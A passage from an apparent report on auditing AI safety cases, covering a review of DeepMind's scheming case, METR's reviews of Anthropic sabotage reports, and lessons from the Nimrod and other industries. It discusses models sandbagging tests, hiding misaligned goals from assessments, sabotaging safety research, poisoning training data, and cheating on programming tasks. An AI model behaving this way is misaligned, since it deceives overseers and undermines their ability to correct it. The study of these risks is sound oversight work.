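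CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its losses were less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't directly show that someone could cause such harm on purpose without great stealth. DeepMind could narrow the premise to say that ordinary oversight stops deliberate sabotage, but it would then have to explain why controls that missed an honest mistake would catch sabotage.

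The reviewers briefly mention a third case that fits better. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader hid unauthorised positions. The trader acted deliberately and the loss was well above the threshold, although people could argue about how much stealth it took.

### Grading the tests

Barrett and colleagues used the idea behind the likelihood ratio to grade the test evidence, but on a verbal scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They considered whether the tests measure the ability in question (*proxy validity*), whether the model really did badly on them (*performance*), and whether the results show that the model would also lack the ability in real use (*transfer*).

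| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Performance | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Transfer | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The tests therefore gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim DeepMind needed, which was about what the model could do in deployment.

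The number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one kind of task, and the reviewers thought the whole set amounted to about three distinct tests. A model could also fail for reasons unrelated to situational awareness, such as being bad at using tools. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

The team had also tried to weigh the evidence numerically. The two people who did this found it useful for making themselves look at the evidence from different angles, but said the outputs were "not directly useful". The estimates were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Most of the dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing, and that could not be resolved by calculation.

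Even the verbal grades were hard to apply consistently. In one appendix, the reviewers treat two of the stealth tests as giving little evidence about stealth either way, but in another they count the same two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Two people grading the tests separately might have caught the inconsistency.

### The three counter-cases

A counter-case is a reviewer's structured argument that the conclusion of a safety case does not hold. In their templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend building one to find doubts. A single defeater applies to one part of an argument, whereas a counter-case can combine several problems that look minor separately. The three counter-cases in the DeepMind review are fairly modest. They are arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

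The first attacks the use of tests to prove that an ability is absent. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might deliberately do badly but did not rule this out, so the results could understate what the model can do. The reviewers add that regulators and engineers in other industries often want failure probabilities of around one in a billion when a system could cause severe harm. Testing alone cannot show that. Even with perfectly representative trials and no failures, 95% confidence would take $n$ trials, where

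$$(1 - 10^{-9})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 3 \text{ billion}$$

This point is correct, but it would defeat any safety case that relied mainly on tests, however good they were, so it can't help a reviewer tell a careful case from a careless one. The objections about overlapping tests and deliberate failure are more useful because DeepMind could address them.

The second counter-case is against relying on human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. AI systems can produce more output than people can check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If AI also helps to build the monitors, oversight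 partly depends on the AI it is meant to control.

The third is that a developer cannot justify deployment by testing the product alone. Test results for one version may not apply after an update, and someone has to check that the testing software works. The developer also needs competent safety staff and managers who will resist commercial pressure. The reviewers point out that DeepMind described some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary", and think a proper check on staff competence would have caught such weaknesses before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

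### How much the review establishes

Barrett and colleagues held DeepMind's safety case to the standards they would expect of a document supporting a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The company cited the safety case in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its safety framework called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The team came up with 14 possible purposes for the safety case, including supporting a deployment decision, encouraging further research and heading off regulation.

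If the document was only a research paper, much of the third counter-case no longer applies, since researchers don't normally publish their employer's management procedures with their results. The missing hazard records would also be less surprising, and DeepMind may have had them unpublished. The problems with the two premises remain, because a research paper should not label an analogy "threat modelling and examples" either.

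The review team deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a sensible way to counter a developer's optimism, but it can produce the opposite bias. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, had also helped create Assurance 2.0, the approach that the review used and recommended. Some of the criticisms are that DeepMind broke the rules of a notation. These deserve less weight than criticisms that a premise has no support, since an argument can break such rules and still be sound.

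The published review includes no reply from DeepMind, but the company's own list of doubts shows where the two sides already agreed. They differed mainly over how to handle those doubts. DeepMind called them important but expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed DeepMind had accepted them as residual doubts, and objected that it had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also praised DeepMind's unusually explicit argument and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. A vaguer safety case would have given them much less to criticise, so the number of defeaters in a review is a poor way to compare developers.

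### Doubts generated by language models

Four person-months is a long time for a company that releases several models a year. In 2020, *Assurance 2.0* envisaged software that would help to search for defeaters and build counter-cases. Researchers have since tried using language models to find doubts, but the published studies tested models that are now years out of date. One of the earliest studies, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2024), only asked the model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation.

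In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024) compared doubts generated by a language model with those listed by human analysts. They gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one about protecting the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and the other about a drone's battery. Of the 123 doubts the analysts had listed across the two cases, the model fully matched more than half, partly matched over a third and missed 17.

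The model tended to miss doubts about unstated assumptions. For example, one claim about the collider relied on monitoring a certain signal, but none of the doubts the model generated was about whether that was the right signal. This is a serious weakness for an audit of judgment, which depends on finding such assumptions. The researchers also showed the model one claim at a time, so the study provides little evidence of whether it could find a faulty inference from one claim to another.

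The model also generated five reasonable doubts about the drone that the analysts had overlooked, including that it might have to dodge attacking birds. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about budget constraints. The researchers did not report how many suggestions were useless, so a reviewer can't estimate how long sorting through them would take.

Newer work suggests that people may not agree on which doubts are useless. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 172 doubts that GPT-4 had generated about the collider and a car's cruise control. Two human reviewers had graded how well each doubt described the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. For the reasons given in the cruise control doubts, they agreed on 42 of 75 grades, or 56%. Given how often each reviewer used each grade, chance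 alone would have produced about 57%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was therefore slightly negative:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.56 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx -0.02$$

Agreement was higher on other parts of the doubts, but never above 0.44. Each reviewer gave the top grade to roughly 70% of the reasons, so they rated the model similarly overall but disagreed about which of its doubts were good. In the earlier study, two researchers reached a kappa of 0.81 when judging whether the model's doubts matched the analysts'. Recognising a known doubt seems much easier than judging the value of a new one.

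Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to grade the doubts, mainly using cases where the two reviewers had agreed, and tested it on cases where they had disagreed. It averaged 0.84 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. However, a grade seems to have counted as correct if it matched either reviewer, which is easy when the reviewers disagree. The software scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately. It also gave the top grade about 92% of the time, compared with 55% and 68% for the two reviewers, so it would filter out very few weak doubts.

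Today's models are far more capable and may miss fewer doubts, but better models won't resolve a disagreement between people about which doubts matter. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), earlier researchers had used language models to write safety cases and find defeaters, but not to review whole cases. An auditor could first test a model by planting known flaws in a safety case, including some unstated assumptions, and counting how many the model finds. Two people could then separately judge the other doubts it raises. At 15 minutes each, checking 172 doubts would take one person about 43 hours.

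## Recording judgments and disagreements

When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, they had to guess which decision it supported and whether the company had knowingly accepted its remaining doubts. Somebody at Google DeepMind probably knew, but people forget their reasons or change jobs, so a developer that wants others to be able to check a judgment later has to write it down when making it.

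### A judgment register

A *judgment register* is a table that records each judgment the conclusion depends on, with enough detail for a stranger to reconstruct it. The invented developer's clearest candidate is its belief that safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. That began as an analyst's guess, but suppose the developer has since tested it. The entry might look like this:

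| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Safeguards stop 99% of novices' attempts to get weapons help, on every route to the model |
| Who judged, and when | Head of safeguards, March 3 |
| Evidence | Testers made 400 attempts and four got through |
| Step beyond the evidence | Real attackers will be no more skilled than the testers |
| Alternatives considered | 97%, if attackers find newer bypasses. Set aside because staff fixed every earlier bypass within a week |
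| Confidence | 85% that the true share is above 96% |
| Dissent | The security lead estimates 95%, because testers tried only published bypasses |
| Effect on the conclusion | At 95%, the estimate is 0.025 extra attacks a year, which is over the limit of 0.02 |
| What would overturn it | Outside testers get through more than 4% of the time, or someone finds a route without safeguards |
| Expires | At the next change to the model or safeguards, or on September 3 |

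The 4% comes from the developer's own formula. With ten novices a year and a gain of 5 percentage points, the estimate reaches the limit when

$$10 \times 0.05 \times (1 - s) = 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1 - s = 0.04$$

Four failures in 400 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%, so a rate above 4% would probably have produced more failures in the test. The security lead's objection is more serious because it concerns whether the testers resemble attackers, and more attempts by the same testers would not settle that. A reader who saw only "99%" would not know that a senior colleague disagreed by enough to change the decision.

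Developers often leave out what would overturn a judgment. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR suggested that the company spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion. It is best to record this before the results arrive, because afterwards people can usually find a reason to discount a bad result.

### Separating information from judgment

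US intelligence agencies adopted rules for recording judgments after they wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress ordered reforms in 2004, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued directive ICD 203 in 2007. Under the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it, explain what follows if it is wrong, and identify signs that would change their judgment. They should also consider plausible alternatives, explain any change from earlier reports, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

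The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgment is. An analyst could think a novice is unlikely to succeed but have little confidence in that estimate because it comes from a trial of 40 people. The directive prohibits analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse them.

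The paper *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind these rules: people can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested the first assumption in *Better Together*. Fifteen people with graduate training in the humanities scored 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems, using most of the official scoring guide. Even after training, a single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.37, where 1 is perfect. Averaging three raters raised it to 0.61, which is borderline good. Dropping the criterion about charts and other visuals raised it to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have. Professional evaluators may do better, but they face harder reports. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three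 raters, which seems a sensible minimum for grading AI risk reports too.

There is less evidence that the directive made analysts more accurate. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, reports, citing a 2011 article, that intelligence products have steadily improved. However, evaluators measured that improvement against the directive's standards, so it shows better compliance but not necessarily more accurate predictions. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that analysts' norms come more from prestigious insiders than from research on judgment, and that some current practices could be making analysis worse.

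Compliance has also been patchy. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023), new analysts at three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command were not trained in the directive during the pandemic. Confidence levels have caused particular trouble. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), based on information up to April 2019, describes agencies that disagreed about what "high", "moderate" and "low" meant, and analysts who seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. The 2015 revision did not end the confusion. Readers learn nothing from a field that everyone fills in with the same word, so the invented entry gives a probability and the point at which the decision would change.

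### Traceable accounts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also asks its authors to explain how they weighed the evidence. They write a *traceable account* for each key finding, following the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The account describes the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how much agreement there is in the evidence and among experts. It can also explain how the authors reconciled conflicting lines of evidence.

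Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. Authors can then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Reporting both ratings would have helped readers of Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, because the final result of 0 out of 16 looks like high agreement but rested on limited evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues also want authors to report certainty separately for any finding that depends on another finding. In Anthropic's August 2026 report, that would apply to every claim that depends on the models lacking strong covert capabilities.

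The IPCC and ODNI both define their likelihood terms with numbers, but the numbers differ:

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

An intelligence analyst could call a 15% chance of catastrophe "very unlikely", while an IPCC author could only call it "unlikely". An AI developer that uses these words without numbers leaves readers to choose a scale.

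The guidance has not made the IPCC's confidence ratings fully reproducible. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* describes the framework as hard to apply and says authors often base confidence statements on expert judgment instead of a transparent, replicable process. A traceable account can therefore show readers where judgment was used without making it easier for another team to reach the same rating.

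### How financial auditors handle estimates

Company accounts contain estimates of things nobody can yet observe, such as how many borrowers will fail to repay a bank. Under the international standard ISA 540, last substantially revised in 2018, an auditor can test the methods, data and assumptions that managers used, or produce an independent estimate to compare with theirs. The auditor also checks how earlier estimates turned out. An AI developer could likewise compare the misuse it predicted in its last risk report with the misuse later found in its logs.

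ISA 540 also requires auditors to consider whether managers' judgments show signs of bias, even if each is reasonable on its own. The invented developer's original choices gave an estimate of 0.005 extra attacks a year. An equally defensible set would be 25 novices instead of 10, a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 5, and safeguards that stop 98% of attempts instead of 99%:

$$25 \times 0.10 \times 0.02 = 0.05$$

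That is ten times the original estimate and well over the limit, although no single number changed by more than a factor of 2.5. If the register lists the alternatives beside each choice, a reviewer can see whether the developer kept choosing the value that favoured release. Ten such choices in a row would need an explanation, even though one alone means little.

Auditors don't always question estimates as hard as such rules imply. Emily Griffith, Jacqueline Hammersley and Kathryn Kadous interviewed experienced auditors for a study published in 2015, before the current ISA 540 was issued. They found that auditors tended to check the separate parts of management's model instead of asking whether the estimate as a whole was reasonable. A reviewer of an AI risk report could make the same mistake by confirming every number in a formula that leaves out the main danger.

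In the United States, auditors of most public companies must also tell investors which parts of the audit were hardest. AS 3101, a standard adopted in 2017, calls these *critical audit matters*. A matter qualifies if the auditor discussed it, or had to discuss it, with the company's audit committee, if it relates to material accounts or disclosures, and if it involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. The auditor explains why each matter was critical and how the audit dealt with it. For an AI risk report, the equivalent would be a page or two on the few judgments the reviewers found hardest.

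In a 2023 paper in *The Accounting Review*, Jenna Burke and colleagues found no significant stock market reaction to the American disclosures, but they found that companies changed the footnotes their auditors had referred to. Managers may therefore explain an estimate more carefully when they know an auditor will draw attention to it, even if investors take little notice. The result doesn't show that the estimates themselves improved.

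### METR's sabotage reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, from October 2025 and March 2026, are good examples of how to record disagreement. METR gives each major claim three separate ratings. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and included everything it could easily have supplied. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. The third is METR's own view of the claim, which can draw on evidence from elsewhere. METR also labels each problem minor, significant or critical, as it did when reviewing Anthropic's argument about automated research.

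METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives these ratings for the overall conclusion and the four general claims behind it:

| Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| 1. Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
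| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR could easily agree with Claim 2, which only describes what Anthropic found. That finding is reassuring only if Claim 3 is also true, and METR was uncertain about that. It expected models to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. For example, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR also objected that Anthropic never specified how much or what kind of misbehaviour would point to dangerous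 goals.

Readers can trace this doubt through the rest of the review. Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe, and for three of them METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk was low: subtly underperforming on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging decisions in governments. Anthropic relied on the alignment assessment for all three.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's list of load-bearing claims, which determine whether the assessment applies to later models. It wanted Anthropic to add that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that plausibly gives the model greater opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. Without that claim, the argument about sabotage inside other AI companies would be much weaker. METR cited the 2025 report as a precedent for including it. If a developer kept one register across reports,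 it would have to give a reason for dropping such a claim.

Some of the evidence was private. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and when an answer led METR to remove a problem, METR marked it "resolved by private correspondence". For instance, METR asked why Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks less often than earlier models, and dropped the issue after Anthropic explained. The public can't judge the explanation, but at least knows that METR asked for one and accepted it.

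Private answers sometimes raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR that there were methodological problems with its test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

During the 2025 review, METR used a written checklist to find unstated assumptions. One assumption was that Anthropic had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour, since such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that any training pressure on the model's written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.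 METR published the checklist questions, which other reviewers can reuse, but Anthropic's answers remain unpublished.

METR also checked the scope of Anthropic's redactions, the reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements. METR accepted the five redactions in the 2026 report overall, but thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage, and noted that another passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. In 2025, the most important redactions concerned differences between models, and Anthropic added a summary of these at METR's suggestion.

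Reviewers also have to decide which version of their criticism to publish. In 2025, METR published only its final review, which listed nine minor and three significant issues. An earlier version had listed 17 minor and six significant issues, but readers can't see most of what changed. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original report and the revised one, and recommended the first review. The second review leaves out two significant and six minor issues that no longer applied, but lists them in an appendix. One was that Anthropic had based its central argument for Claim 1 on misalignment arising from reinforcement learning, when other stages of training could also cause it. The first review shows how well Anthropic reasoned before METR helped, which helps readers decide how far to trust a report that nobody has reviewed.

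### Defeater Cards and dismissed doubts

In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues proposed a standard form called a Defeater Card for recording one doubt about a safety case. They drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things the record should contain, then arranged the form under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The "why" part covers the reason for the doubt, the assumptions behind it and its severity. The "how" part covers what the developer did about the doubt, the limits of that response and any remaining risk.

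They consider reasons especially important when someone dismisses a doubt. Suppose a reviewer objects that volunteers in the invented trial had only a day with the model, and the developer replies that longer use would not help because the model keeps no memory between conversations. Six months later, the developer adds permanent memory. If the record includes the reason for the dismissal, the next reviewer can see that it no longer holds and reopen the doubt, whereas a reviewer who finds only the word "dismissed" will probably move on.

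Recording reasons also makes it harder to dismiss doubts for convenience. But the developer decides which doubts to record on cards and can leave out the serious ones, so Gohar and colleagues also suggest outside assessments and automated searches of logs and past failures.

A completed card can still contain weak reasoning. In one of the two main examples, about a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft, the card lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, with no explanation of how. The other example is about circuits made of DNA, and neither concerns a language model. Nobody has yet tested whether using the cards helps reviewers find more problems.

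### Long records and guarded staff

A Defeater Card has about two dozen fields, so a team with 100 doubts would have to fill in about 2,400. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge how much work this takes and advise recording only the critical context. In a register with hundreds of entries, readers can also easily miss the few judgments that could change the decision, and a developer could deliberately hide those judgments by recording every minor one too.

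One remedy, modeled on critical audit matters, is for the developer to keep the full register for reviewers and open its public report with a short list of the judgments its conclusions most depend on, including the strongest dissent on each. Someone outside the team that wrote the report should choose the list, or at least check it against the register, because the team has a motive to leave out its weakest points.

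Disclosure can also make people less honest. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, an opinion piece about the CIA in The Contrarian, argues that public disputes over past judgments teach analysts to hedge and to avoid subjects that might cause trouble. This could be why analysts seem to habitually choose "moderate" confidence, although unclear definitions could also explain it. An AI researcher who thinks a model has a 40% chance of being dangerous might write "uncertain" if colleagues, journalists or a court could later read the number.

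Defeater Cards publish people's expertise without their names, which offers some protection. This works less well in a group as small as the one behind Anthropic's weapons finding for Claude Mythos 5.1, where a description such as "a chemist who disagreed" might identify someone. In such cases, an outside reviewer could read the full register in confidence and publish only how many people dissented and whether any of their estimates would have changed the decision.

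## What assurance review has achieved in other industries

Mapping claims, raising doubts and keeping registers take time, so it matters whether similar work has caught dangerous mistakes in other industries. One of the best-documented cases is a failure, in which a British military aircraft caught fire about 18 months after engineers completed its safety case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review, and a training company has reprinted his 2009 summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in the lower fuselage, most likely after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. Manufacturers had created the danger in three steps,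 fitting the pipe in about 1969, adding a further hot-air system in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The Nimrod safety case should have caught this. According to *normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

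BAE Systems had listed the fire risk from the pipe as Hazard H73. But it left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified", with no risk rating. H73 was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team later rated H73 "tolerable".

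Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork. The table compares what they relied on with what a reviewer could have found. It draws mainly on the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

| What the safety case relied on | What a reviewer could have found |
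|---|---|
| The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years | The permanent refuelling equipment was only about half that old |
| A system in the compartment would detect and put out a fire | The compartment had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
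| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988 |
| Hazard H73 was tolerable | BAE Systems had never properly assessed it |

The statements about the fire system, the pipe and the insulation were errors of fact. Somebody could have corrected them by inspecting an aircraft or talking to its crew, but few people at the Nimrod's base knew the safety case existed.

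The leak rate, the "tolerable" rating and the reliance on 30 years of flying were judgments, and an audit should have flagged all three. If the leak rate applied to a whole aircraft, it would take about 3,400 aircraft flying day and night to produce 30 leaks a year. If it applied to a single coupling, the mismatch would be smaller, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls the rate far too optimistic.

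The Nimrod's flying record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded. Flights before 1989 predated the permanent refuelling equipment, so they could not show whether it was safe, and at least three Nimrods had already crashed or ditched for other reasons, including one with a fire that nobody could put out. The judgment that the aircraft was safe anyway was also the hardest to find, because it affected how carefully people checked everything else without having to appear in the argument. In a key assumptions check, reviewers would have asked what must be true to justify approving a safety case with 40% of its hazards open, which might have exposed that judgment.

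Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He knew which hazard had turned out to be fatal, but a reviewer in 2005 did not need that hindsight, because the number of open hazards was reason enough to withhold approval.

The review made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write them in-house, make them much shorter, and give pilots and maintenance crews a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In December 2009, the defence secretary told Parliament that the government would create a military aviation authority, as UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases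 but rejected them.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The inquiry reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began.

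### How reviewers work in established industries

In 2007, Tim Kelly, who had helped develop Goal Structuring Notation, set out a staged way to review a safety argument. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), published by a British association of safety engineers, includes a version with five steps:

1. **Understand the argument** by identifying its claims, its evidence and the links between them.
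2. **Check its form**, for instance by looking for circular reasoning.
3. **Check its expression**, to see whether the author has written enough for anyone to judge it.
4. **Criticise the reasoning**, asking whether the premises are relevant, cover the whole claim and would still support it if the evidence changed a little.
5. **Audit the evidence**, making sure that it exists and supports the claim.

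For the last step, the standard gives the example of a claim that engineers have closed every hazard in the log. A reviewer should check this claim by opening the log, and that check alone would have stopped the Nimrod safety case. For the fourth step, according to the standard, a requirement barely met on pessimistic assumptions can be more persuasive than one met comfortably on optimistic ones. The hypothetical developer's comfortable margin, for example, depended on a guess about its safeguards.

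SCSC considers omitted evidence one of the hardest things to deal with, because the search for it has no natural end and takes extensive knowledge of the field. A reviewer could follow all five steps and still not know that Nimrod crews used the hot pipe in flight.

Another practice is to write a separate *confidence argument*, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues introduced in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. It gives the reasons to believe the safety argument, which describes how engineers have controlled each hazard. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* gives the example of a safety argument that covers every hazard on a list. The confidence argument then has to show why the list is complete.

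Many of the judgments an auditor looks for belong in the confidence argument. Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient is one, because it is about whether the company's list of dangers is complete rather than about any particular danger. But separating the two arguments doesn't test either of them. The Nimrod team, for example, could have written a confidence argument that cited 30 years of flying and QinetiQ's approval.

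British defence projects can also appoint an independent safety auditor, a person or team from outside the project who checks whether the engineers followed their safety plan and whether their work is sound. The auditor has to examine opinions as well as tests, because Ministry of Defence (2007) guidance allows "judgmental information" as evidence in a safety case. On the Nimrod, the project team never properly appointed anyone to audit the safety case and QinetiQ never clarified its own role, so each organisation could assume that another was doing the checking.

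Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes the principles its inspectors use to assess the safety cases of nuclear sites. One principle is that operators should point out where their safety case is optimistic or uncertain, and how much this matters. Inspectors then examine a sample of the safety case, concentrating on what matters most for safety. An AI developer could, with little effort, point out where its own risk assessment is optimistic or uncertain, and a reviewer could use this to choose which claims to examine first.

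Even a strong regulator has not solved the problem of paper safety. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent report for the British government, recommended that safety cases return to being documents for operators' own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". It mainly criticised cost, delay and excessive caution, so it is not evidence that inspectors miss dangers.

### Whether reviewers find the flaws

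Accident inquiries can't show how often review works, because they don't cover the accidents that review prevented. Studies of reviewers would be better evidence, but there are few. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are.

The most informative study is *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. Two of the team separately read three real safety cases, or parts of them, and marked any faulty reasoning. They then compared their findings and agreed on a final list.

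| Safety case | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Some of the flaws were basic. In one argument, three of the four reasons for believing that a training course was well designed were only that someone had specified parts of it. Another argument was that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was, but it left out what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to the next.

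The two reviewers found only eight of the 45 flaws in common. Reviewer A stopped marking an error that kept recurring, while reviewer B marked it every time, but leaving out that whole category lowers the overlap slightly, to four out of 29. Since the reviewers agreed on the final list after talking, much of the difference probably came from flaws that one of them had overlooked.

A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough idea of how many flaws both reviewers missed. Reviewer A found eight of reviewer B's 26, or 31%. If A found the same share of all the flaws, the total would be

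$$\frac{27 \times 26}{8} \approx 88$$

So the two reviewers together would have missed 43 flaws, almost half of the total. Without the recurring category, the same calculation gives a total of about 61 flaws, of which they found 29. These figures are only illustrative, because they rely on very few matches and assume that every flaw was equally easy to find. They are still a good reason to use more than two reviewers.

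Greenwell and colleagues chose safety cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and two of the three were preliminary. They examined only the reasoning, so nobody knows whether any of the flaws they found concealed a real danger. The study therefore shows that outsiders can find weak arguments, but not that finding them prevents accidents.

The safety case for storing waste in clay was the strongest, and its weaknesses resemble those in AI risk reports. It had to argue that the site would stay safe for at least ten million years, and it stated that the choice of scenarios "remains a matter of expert judgment". The reviewers thought it should have listed the scenarios that the experts had considered and rejected, with reasons. It also called its treatment of uncertainty conservative without giving evidence, and assumed that people who might disturb the site in future would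 have roughly present-day technology.

A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find. Greenwell and colleagues planned similar controlled trials with students and engineers, but published experiments with human reviewers of safety cases are hard to find. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) planted defects in 47 software design documents, had AI reviewers look for them, and used other AI models to judge whether each review had found the defect. It also gave the judges descriptions of fake defects, which can reveal judges that report matches that aren't there. Someone could run the same experiment on human reviewers of AI risk reports.

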